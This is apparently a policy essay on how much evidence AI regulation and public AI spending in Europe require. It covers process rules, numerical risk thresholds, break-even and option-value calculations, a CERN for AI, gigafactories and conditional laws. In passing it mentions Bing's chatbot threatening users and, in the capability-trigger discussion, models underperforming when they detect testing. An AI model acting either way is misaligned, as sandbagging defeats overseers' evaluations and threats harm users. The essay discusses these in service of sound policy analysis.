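Newsom's veto was part of a wider argument about "evidence-based" AI policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues took the milder position that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks if they pursue "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for less committal measures on weaker evidence.

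Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, in part because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure in a laboratory than others, and technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI.

A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Even if every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be 0.9⁹, or 39%. Nine safe flights were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, and a few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that AI is safe.

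Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to list ingredients on the label is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

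They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States had adopted one at federal level. The three state laws have since introduced several of the measures missing from federal law.

A strong argument for compulsory rules is that companies can otherwise have a legal reason not to document risks. Lawyers often advise staff not to record dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. A company that investigates a risk can therefore end up in a worse legal position than one that doesn't. Requiring every developer to document its risks would remove that disadvantage.

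Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who called for a high standard had undisclosed industry ties, and that tobacco and oil interests once used similar language to delay regulation. That is a good reason to check the claims of people with money at stake, but it does not show that the claims are wrong. Asking for better evidence before passing a very expensive law would be sensible whoever did it.

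They make a better case for process rules in general than for the claim that such rules can do little harm. They call the danger of regulating too many companies "practically negligible", since the result is only some extra paperwork. That is probably true of registering a model, but less obviously true of 15 duties at once, especially for a small company. The largest developers, though, had already promised to do much of the work.

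The evidence may also reach too few people. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Officials will know more than they do today, but independent researchers may not. Years of reports could also contain no warning of a disaster if no smaller accidents come before it, which the Challenger example suggests is possible.

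Expert reports for governments partly support Casper and colleagues. The California report that led to SB 53, which had Bommasani as a lead author, came out four months after their paper and moved closer to their position on transparency. It argued that good evidence includes modelling and experience from other industries as well as harm that has already happened. For example, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be devastating. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led for some 30 governments, had already described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Early rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. That report does not recommend particular laws.

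### Limits expressed as numbers

Some researchers would prefer figures to words like "material". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, show that other industries already use them. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

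A limit on AI risk might specify how much a model may increase the chance of a biological attack. Koessler and colleagues think such a limit would stop companies from waiting until they see their own test results to decide how much risk is acceptable. But AI risk estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

An invented example shows why the limit would be so hard to enforce. Suppose a government allows a model to add no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that 50 untrained people a year would seriously try to use the model for one. The model could then raise each person's chance of success by at most

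0.0001 / 50 = 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000.

Suppose researchers gave the model to 153 novices, the number in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and all of them failed. The researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 2%, which is 10,000 times the limit. They would need around 1.5 million novices to confirm that the model complied.

Testing for a capability is much easier than estimating risk, so Koessler and colleagues would give risk limits only a supporting role for now. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The thresholds could be defined by capability or by estimated risk, and companies have mostly chosen capability.

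The AI Act and the three state laws set no maximum probability of catastrophe. The European code requires tiers based on capability and lets developers add risk estimates. This approach is reasonable while risk estimates are so poor, but it leaves private companies to decide how much danger the public should accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision. A regulator could start by publishing a nonbinding risk target, as the NRC did for reactors, and asking each developer to explain why its capability tiers would meet it.

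## Does public investment need a lower probability than legislation?

Public investment does not always need a lower probability than legislation. A small research grant needs a lower probability of disaster than a ban on frontier models, but a chain of publicly funded data centres needs a higher one than a cheap reporting law. The probability needed depends on a measure's cost, its effectiveness, and how much of it a government can undo if the danger turns out not to be real. Governments can often stop funding research, which is why pmanen's distinction between moonshots and legislation seems natural.

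### The case for an easier test

If a government gives a laboratory €50 million and the project fails, taxpayers lose €50 million. The losses from a licensing law have no fixed limit. Companies pay lawyers, wait for permits, and drop some products that nobody else ever hears about. Most of these losses never appear in a government's budget, so ministers can underestimate them for years.

A government can also spread research money over many projects. Suppose each project costs €50 million and has a 5% chance of producing something worth €2 billion. A single project will probably fail, but twenty have a 64% chance of at least one success. Together they cost €1 billion and have an expected benefit of €2 billion. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, uses this reasoning to support a European AI laboratory, in which a few successful "parallel moonshots" could justify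 the whole institution. Legislators can't diversify so easily, because a company can't follow twenty conflicting rules on the same subject. The nearest equivalent is for different states to try different laws, as California, New York and Illinois have done with audits and reporting deadlines.

Public investment and legislation also differ in whether people consent to them. Nobody has to apply for a research grant, but a law binds even developers who think the danger is imaginary, and the state can fine them if they disobey. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting people on the basis of unjustifiable probabilities is most persuasive when applied to legislation, because people who are coerced can fairly ask for better reasons than people who are offered money.

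Public investment is funded by taxes, which are compulsory. A €35 billion programme takes an average of about €78 from each of the EU's 450 million residents, including those who think AI is overrated. Consent is a reason to require a higher probability for a ban than for a grant, but it is a much weaker reason to require a higher probability for a duty on a handful of AI developers than for a programme that everybody has to pay for.

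### How often research bets succeed

The usual model for moonshot research is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), originally called ARPA. It hires programme managers for a few years and gives them wide freedom to choose projects and cancel those that disappoint. The Centre for Future Generations credits the agency with pioneering satellite navigation and with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. This list leaves out the failures, so it doesn't show how often the agency's projects succeed.

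The evidence is better for ARPA-E, an American agency that applies the same model to energy. The US National Academies reviewed its early years in 2017 and found that about half of its projects had published results in scientific journals, a quarter of the teams had attracted further funding, and 13% had obtained patents. The reviewers thought it was too soon to expect any of the technologies to have transformed the energy industry. In 2020 Anna Goldstein and colleagues found that start-ups with early ARPA-E funding patented at about twice the rate of similar companies, but had no clear advantage as businesses.

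The success rate of research depends on what counts as success. In AI safety, a researcher might find a way to detect deception in a model, but this would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the method still worked on much stronger models and developers used it. If there is a 30% chance that the research succeeds, a 30% chance that the method then works on stronger models, and a 30% chance that developers then adopt it, the overall chance is 2.7%. A law requiring developers to use the method might raise the chance of adoption to 90%, and the overall chance to 8.1%. The law would then triple the value of the research, so it would be odd to demand much stronger evidence for one than for the other.

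Pierre Azoulay and colleagues argued in 2019 that the ARPA model suits young technologies in fields where existing funders work badly. AI safety probably fits that description. Building frontier models fits it less well, because private investors already spend enormous sums on them.

### How long laws and programmes last

Laws are easier to change than the case for research assumes. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan followed major American laws passed since the 1950s and found that later Congresses amended many of them. Outright repeal is rarer, and Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found it most likely when a united party regains control of Congress after a long time in the minority.

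The AI Act shows how quickly legislators can revise a law. They took three years to agree on it after the Commission's proposal of April 2021, but delayed its high-risk rules less than two years after it came into force. However, a flawed law can also last for decades. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 made dangerous chemicals so hard to restrict that a court threw out most of a ban on asbestos in 1991, yet Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016.

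Spending programmes are not permanent either. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked American federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that politicians regularly cut, altered and ended them. But they may do so for bad reasons. Pandemic preparedness, for example, lost funding although nobody had shown that pandemics were becoming less likely. A programme that is easy to cancel limits the loss if the risk turns out not to be real, but gives less protection if it is.

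### Money that a government cannot get back

Large construction projects lack most of the flexibility that makes research attractive. The fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar cost about 7 billion marks and never operated. By contrast, the German parliament could have repealed an unnecessary reporting law and ended most of the expense.

A government that built an unwanted data centre could probably recover little of its loss by selling the chips. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and they would be worth least if Europe had built too many data centres. If AI progress stalled or the investment boom ended, other owners would be selling at the same time, and most buyers would probably have disappeared. The building and its power connection may still be useful for something else.

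Some public projects might also add to the danger. Suppose a public laboratory's safety research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, but its competition with private companies makes them all hurry and raises the chance by 0.7 percentage points. Overall, the chance rises to 10.2%. The share of the risk removed in the break-even formula is negative, so no probability of disaster is high enough to justify the laboratory on safety grounds. A law could have the same fault, for example if it drove developers to a country with no rules. In either case, better evidence that AI is dangerous would strengthen the objection to the measure.

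### European research and a CERN for AI

The cheapest European proposals look most like the research that pmanen accepts. The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is a virtual institute that pools data, computing power and money. It started with a €107 million pilot, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025), and the Commission also plans to double yearly AI spending in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to more than €3 billion. Much of this money is meant to help scientists use AI in fields such as health care and disaster prediction, rather than to make AI safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does study dangerous capabilities, has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

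EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes RAISE as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations uses the same name for a proposed institution that it estimates would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, about 300 times as much. Half of the design follows ARPA, with programme directors who fund outside teams. The other half consists of in-house researchers, who would study how models work internally and how to make them reliable, but would also build advanced systems. The institution is meant to eventually be able to advance the most capable AI in the world, which would make it both a safety project and a possible competitor in the AI race.

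Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, argue that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They warn that this might be Europe's last chance to catch up, because doing so becomes more expensive with every year of delay. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year.

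At that rate, waiting two years makes entry about 12 times as expensive. But the same increase weakens the case for entering now, because a laboratory that could afford to reach the frontier today would need 12 times as much money to stay there two years later. A single payment of €35 billion would therefore not keep Europe at the frontier for long. The think tank's own blueprint also cites DeepSeek, a relatively poor Chinese company, as evidence that newcomers can still catch up.

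European governments have so far made smaller investments. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Governments have since agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

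### Gigafactories and the compute build-out

AI gigafactories are very large data centres that the EU hopes companies will build with public support. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes plans for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. The headline cost is €30 billion, of which companies would pay about €20 billion. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still come from America.

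According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the public share of an AI gigafactory, unlike a research grant, is a promise by the EU and its member states to buy computing time once the site is running, and private investors have to pay for construction. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The public therefore loses almost nothing if nobody builds a site, but if companies build one and few Europeans want to use it, governments will have bought computing time they do not need.

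The EU has also divided the money into stages. A project in the tender's second lot can receive up to €200 million of EU funding at first and up to €800 million later, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In principle, this lets officials judge the first stage before paying for the second. But the later money depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Only €1 billion of EU funding is firm, and another €4 billion depends on a political agreement that may have little to do with whether Europe needs more computing power.

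Bidding for the AI gigafactories has gone slowly. In September 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". By October 2026 no bids had arrived, and the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November the organisers extended the deadline for the first lot again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia and three other companies, was preparing a bid to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

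It is also unclear how far the sites would reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. The tender allows global cloud providers to be major customers and exempts some of their services from its sovereignty conditions. Open Future suspects that the customers who make the sites profitable will include the American companies whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce.

The gigafactories are much smaller than the build-out in the Europe 2031 scenario. Their minimum sizes add up to 600,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the gigafactories would need 0.9 gigawatts, while the scenario adds 34. At the gigafactories' price per gigawatt, the scenario's build-out would cost about €1.1 trillion, although private investors would pay for most of it.

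In September 2026 a group of experts published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Its backers include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The strategy aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, a year earlier than in the scenario (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). It doesn't say how to help companies adopt AI, although adoption will largely determine whether Europeans use the capacity. In November the Commission was also considering a €50 billion fund to buy shares in European technology companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*).

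The next table shows what share of the risk each proposal would have to remove to be worth its cost, using the €1,800 billion disaster and the invented 14% probability from earlier sections. It ignores revenue and any benefits the proposals would bring even without a disaster.

| Proposal | Cost | Status in December 2026 | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Funded | 0.04% |
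| European Future AI Lab | Over €1 billion | Agreed, starts in 2027 | 0.4% |
| Gigafactories, public share | €10 billion | Tender under way, most EU money not guaranteed | 4% |
| CERN for AI, full version | €30–35 billion | Proposed | 12–14% |
| Technology equity fund | €50 billion | Under consideration | 20%, less if the shares keep their value |
| Scenario's compute build-out | About €1.1 trillion | Proposed | More than 100% |

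The build-out cannot be justified as insurance against this disaster. It would need to earn most of its cost back from customers, in which case private investors should be willing to fund it. The CERN for AI might be justified, but only if it alone could remove about an eighth of the danger. Among these public investments, the threshold for the largest is about 10,000 times as high as for the smallest.

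### A report before a programme

The most modest proposal is for a study. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND Europe, recommends that the Commission President order an "AGI Preparedness Report". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The researchers think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, but they are very uncertain. Daan Juijn also co-wrote *Europe 2031*, which appeared six months later and proposes far more.

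A politically prominent lead author would write the report with a small team of experts in about six months. They would examine how Europe could benefit from AGI while staying sovereign, how its institutions could prepare for rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable. The report should be explicit about uncertainty, and they would present it to Europe's heads of government.

The case for such a report hardly depends on how likely AGI is. A €5 million report with a 1-in-1,000 chance of persuading governments to drop a mistaken €20 billion programme would save an expected €20 million. It could be just as useful if it persuaded them to start a programme they needed. The danger is that politicians treat a report as a substitute for a decision, or choose an author whose conclusion they already know. The Transformative AI Strategy is similar work done without an official commission,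 so no government has to respond to it.

### Does EU policy follow company speculation?

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) object that the Commission has built policy on claims by the chief executives of American technology companies. In a 2025 speech, von der Leyen said that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. More than 200 scientists and scholars have signed a letter asking for a retraction.

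The objection also concerns the burden the policy places on other people. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% in the area around Dublin in 2023. Shrishak and Birhane point out that Ireland was also at risk of missing its 2030 emissions targets.

Von der Leyen's forecast looks more plausible than it did, though it is still not clearly right. According to METR, AI can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, but Epoch AI found no model that could do Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of its staff. Negele and colleagues acknowledge the argument that AI investment is a bubble, but reply that AGI could still arrive soon even if the bubble burst, just as the internet changed society after the dotcom crash.

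The objection that companies are steering EU policy is more serious for spending than for safety law. Technology companies gain when governments buy computing power and usually lose when governments impose duties on them, so if they had that influence, we would expect more subsidies and lighter rules. In July 2026 the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules and opened the gigafactory tender. This fits the pattern, but it does not prove that companies were behind the delay, which had ordinary administrative reasons. Judges reviewing a ban look for evidence of a real risk, as in the antibiotics cases, but nobody applies that test to a purchase of computing time. If anything, large industrial spending needs more outside scrutiny than it gets.

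### When to wait

The break-even formula treats a decision as now or never. Usually a government can also wait, and this changes the threshold. Suppose that acting now costs 10 and averts a loss of 200 if the risk is real. Let p be the chance that it is real. If the government waits, it will learn the truth, but there is a chance q that delay makes the loss unavoidable. If the risk is real and there is still time, the government pays 10 and averts it. The expected cost of waiting is

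p × [q × 200 + (1 − q) × 10].

The government should act now if the probability multiplied by the bracket is more than 10. If q is 0.5, the bracket is 100 + 5 = 105, so the break-even probability is 10 / 105, or about 9.5%. If q is 0.2, the bracket is 40 + 8 = 48, and the break-even probability rises to about 21%.

| Chance that delay is fatal (q) | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
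| 50% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 0% | Never act early |

The 5% in the first row is the ordinary break-even probability, 10 / 200. Any excess over 5% in the other rows comes from option value. Two ministers who agree that the risk has a 15% chance of being real should therefore make opposite decisions if one thinks there is a 50% chance that delay is fatal and the other thinks 20%. Reddel and Pataki's "last chance" argument amounts to a claim that q, the probability that delay is fatal, is high.

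The example also shows why research that governments can stop is justified at a lower probability. Suppose a measure still costs 10 if the risk is real, but the government can cancel it after spending 4 if the risk proves false. The expected cost of acting now falls from 10 to 4 + 6p. With q at 0.2, the threshold drops from 21% to about 9.5%. The same calculation applies to a law that legislators can repeal. A data centre is closer to the original case, in which the government spends the full 10 whether or not the risk is real.

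The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the classic version of this reasoning in 1974. They asked when society should develop a piece of wilderness that nobody can restore afterwards. They found that if better information is on the way, society should develop less than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify, even if it does not mind taking risks, because leaving the land alone keeps the choice open.

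Irreversibility can support either side of an environmental dispute, as Robert Pindyck explained. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting early, but a factory cannot recover the money it spends on pollution-control equipment, which favours waiting. In AI policy, a company cannot take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and a government cannot recover most of what it spends on chips. Irreversibility therefore supports a temporary restriction on releasing such a model much more strongly than it supports an expensive building programme.

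### Adopting AI slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar ideas to AI in 2023, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but may turn out to be dangerous. Different industries can adopt it at different times. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot go back to the old technology, and they suffer lasting damage.

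Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 13%, and after ten years to 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually at first, then faster as danger comes to seem less likely.

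They also conclude that a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly if the damage it can do grows in proportion to its productivity. A more powerful system does more harm when it fails, so it is worth waiting longer to find out whether it will. Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A uniform tax across industries would help but would generally not be enough, because some industries are much more dangerous than others.

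This model directly challenges the claim that Europe must hurry because AI is so powerful. But it describes a single society that controls its own adoption. If Europe slowed down and the United States did not, Europe would lose some of the growth and might still suffer the disaster. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. If they learn mainly by using AI, slow adoption also delays learning, and it makes more sense to start in industries where failures do little harm.

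In September 2026, von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), which fits the policy the model implies. However, the gigafactories are meant to support "large-scale frontier AI training" (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The two policies are compatible if Europe only wants to catch up while the leaders in AI slow down, but European money alone cannot make them slow down.

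### Laws that wait for evidence

A conditional law can preserve option value without leaving a government unprepared. To continue the example, suppose that q, the probability that delay is fatal, is 0.5. At a cost of 1, legislators could require testing and reporting now and approve stronger powers for later use. Officials would then notice the danger sooner and respond faster, reducing q to 0.2. The expected cost is 1 + 48p, compared with 105p for simply waiting and 10 for acting now, so the conditional law is the best choice when p is between about 1.8% and 19%.

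If a government can choose only between drastic action and doing nothing, it should take drastic action at a probability of 9.5%. Adding the option of a modest first step nearly doubles that threshold and lowers the threshold for doing something to less than 2%. pmanen is right that fully reshaping the law should need a much higher probability than a modest first step, but that step can equally be a law or a grant.

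The result depends on officials recognising the danger. If they miss 40% of the real dangers they could still have stopped, the conditional law costs 1 + 109p and is the best choice only when p is between about 3% and 8%. Above that range, the government should act at once because it cannot rely on a warning.

Legislators can build the condition into a law in several ways.

A capability trigger imposes heavier duties once a model passes a stated test, such as helping novices to make a known pathogen. Officials may discover the capability too late. Models improved so much on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests between April and December 2026 that an annual test could have missed the whole change. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested.

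Companies can also dispute the result. The December test, for example, had no active defenders, so a developer's lawyers could argue that it proved little about a real attack. Legislators can reduce this problem by specifying in advance which test will be used and who will judge it. Lobbyists would then focus on the definition of the test, or on persuading officials to raise the threshold as models approach it.

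**Standby powers** are emergency powers that parliament approves in advance and ministers activate in a crisis. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that lapse after 30 days, but they did not use it against Covid, and Parliament passed a new law instead. Governments may also keep such powers for too long. American presidents, for example, have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A standby power to suspend an AI model would be useful only if officials had already rehearsed using it and knew which computers were running the model.

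A law with a sunset clause expires on a fixed date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. Opponents of the 1994 US ban on assault weapons only had to block its renewal, and it lapsed in 2004. But legislators may renew a law out of habit or fear. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were due to expire. A sunset clause in an AI licensing law would give the industry a date by which to lobby against renewal, and a few years without a serious incident might persuade legislators that the danger had passed.

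A **review clause** requires officials to assess the law at set intervals and allows them to recommend changes. This is the mildest condition, because legislators can ignore the assessment. It also gives companies a regular opportunity to ask for weaker rules. A review works better if the law lists in advance the findings that would justify tightening or relaxing it. Russell Alexander asked in 1976 which findings would justify changing the plan for swine flu vaccination.

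A conditional law would have a more obvious trigger if it covered the loss of foreign AI rather than a catastrophe. If Washington cut off access to frontier models, as it did in June 2026, everybody would know within hours. The law could then let governments reserve European computing capacity for hospitals and power companies. But it could only redirect machines that Europe already had, because the organisers expect a gigafactory to take up to 18 months after selection to start operating.
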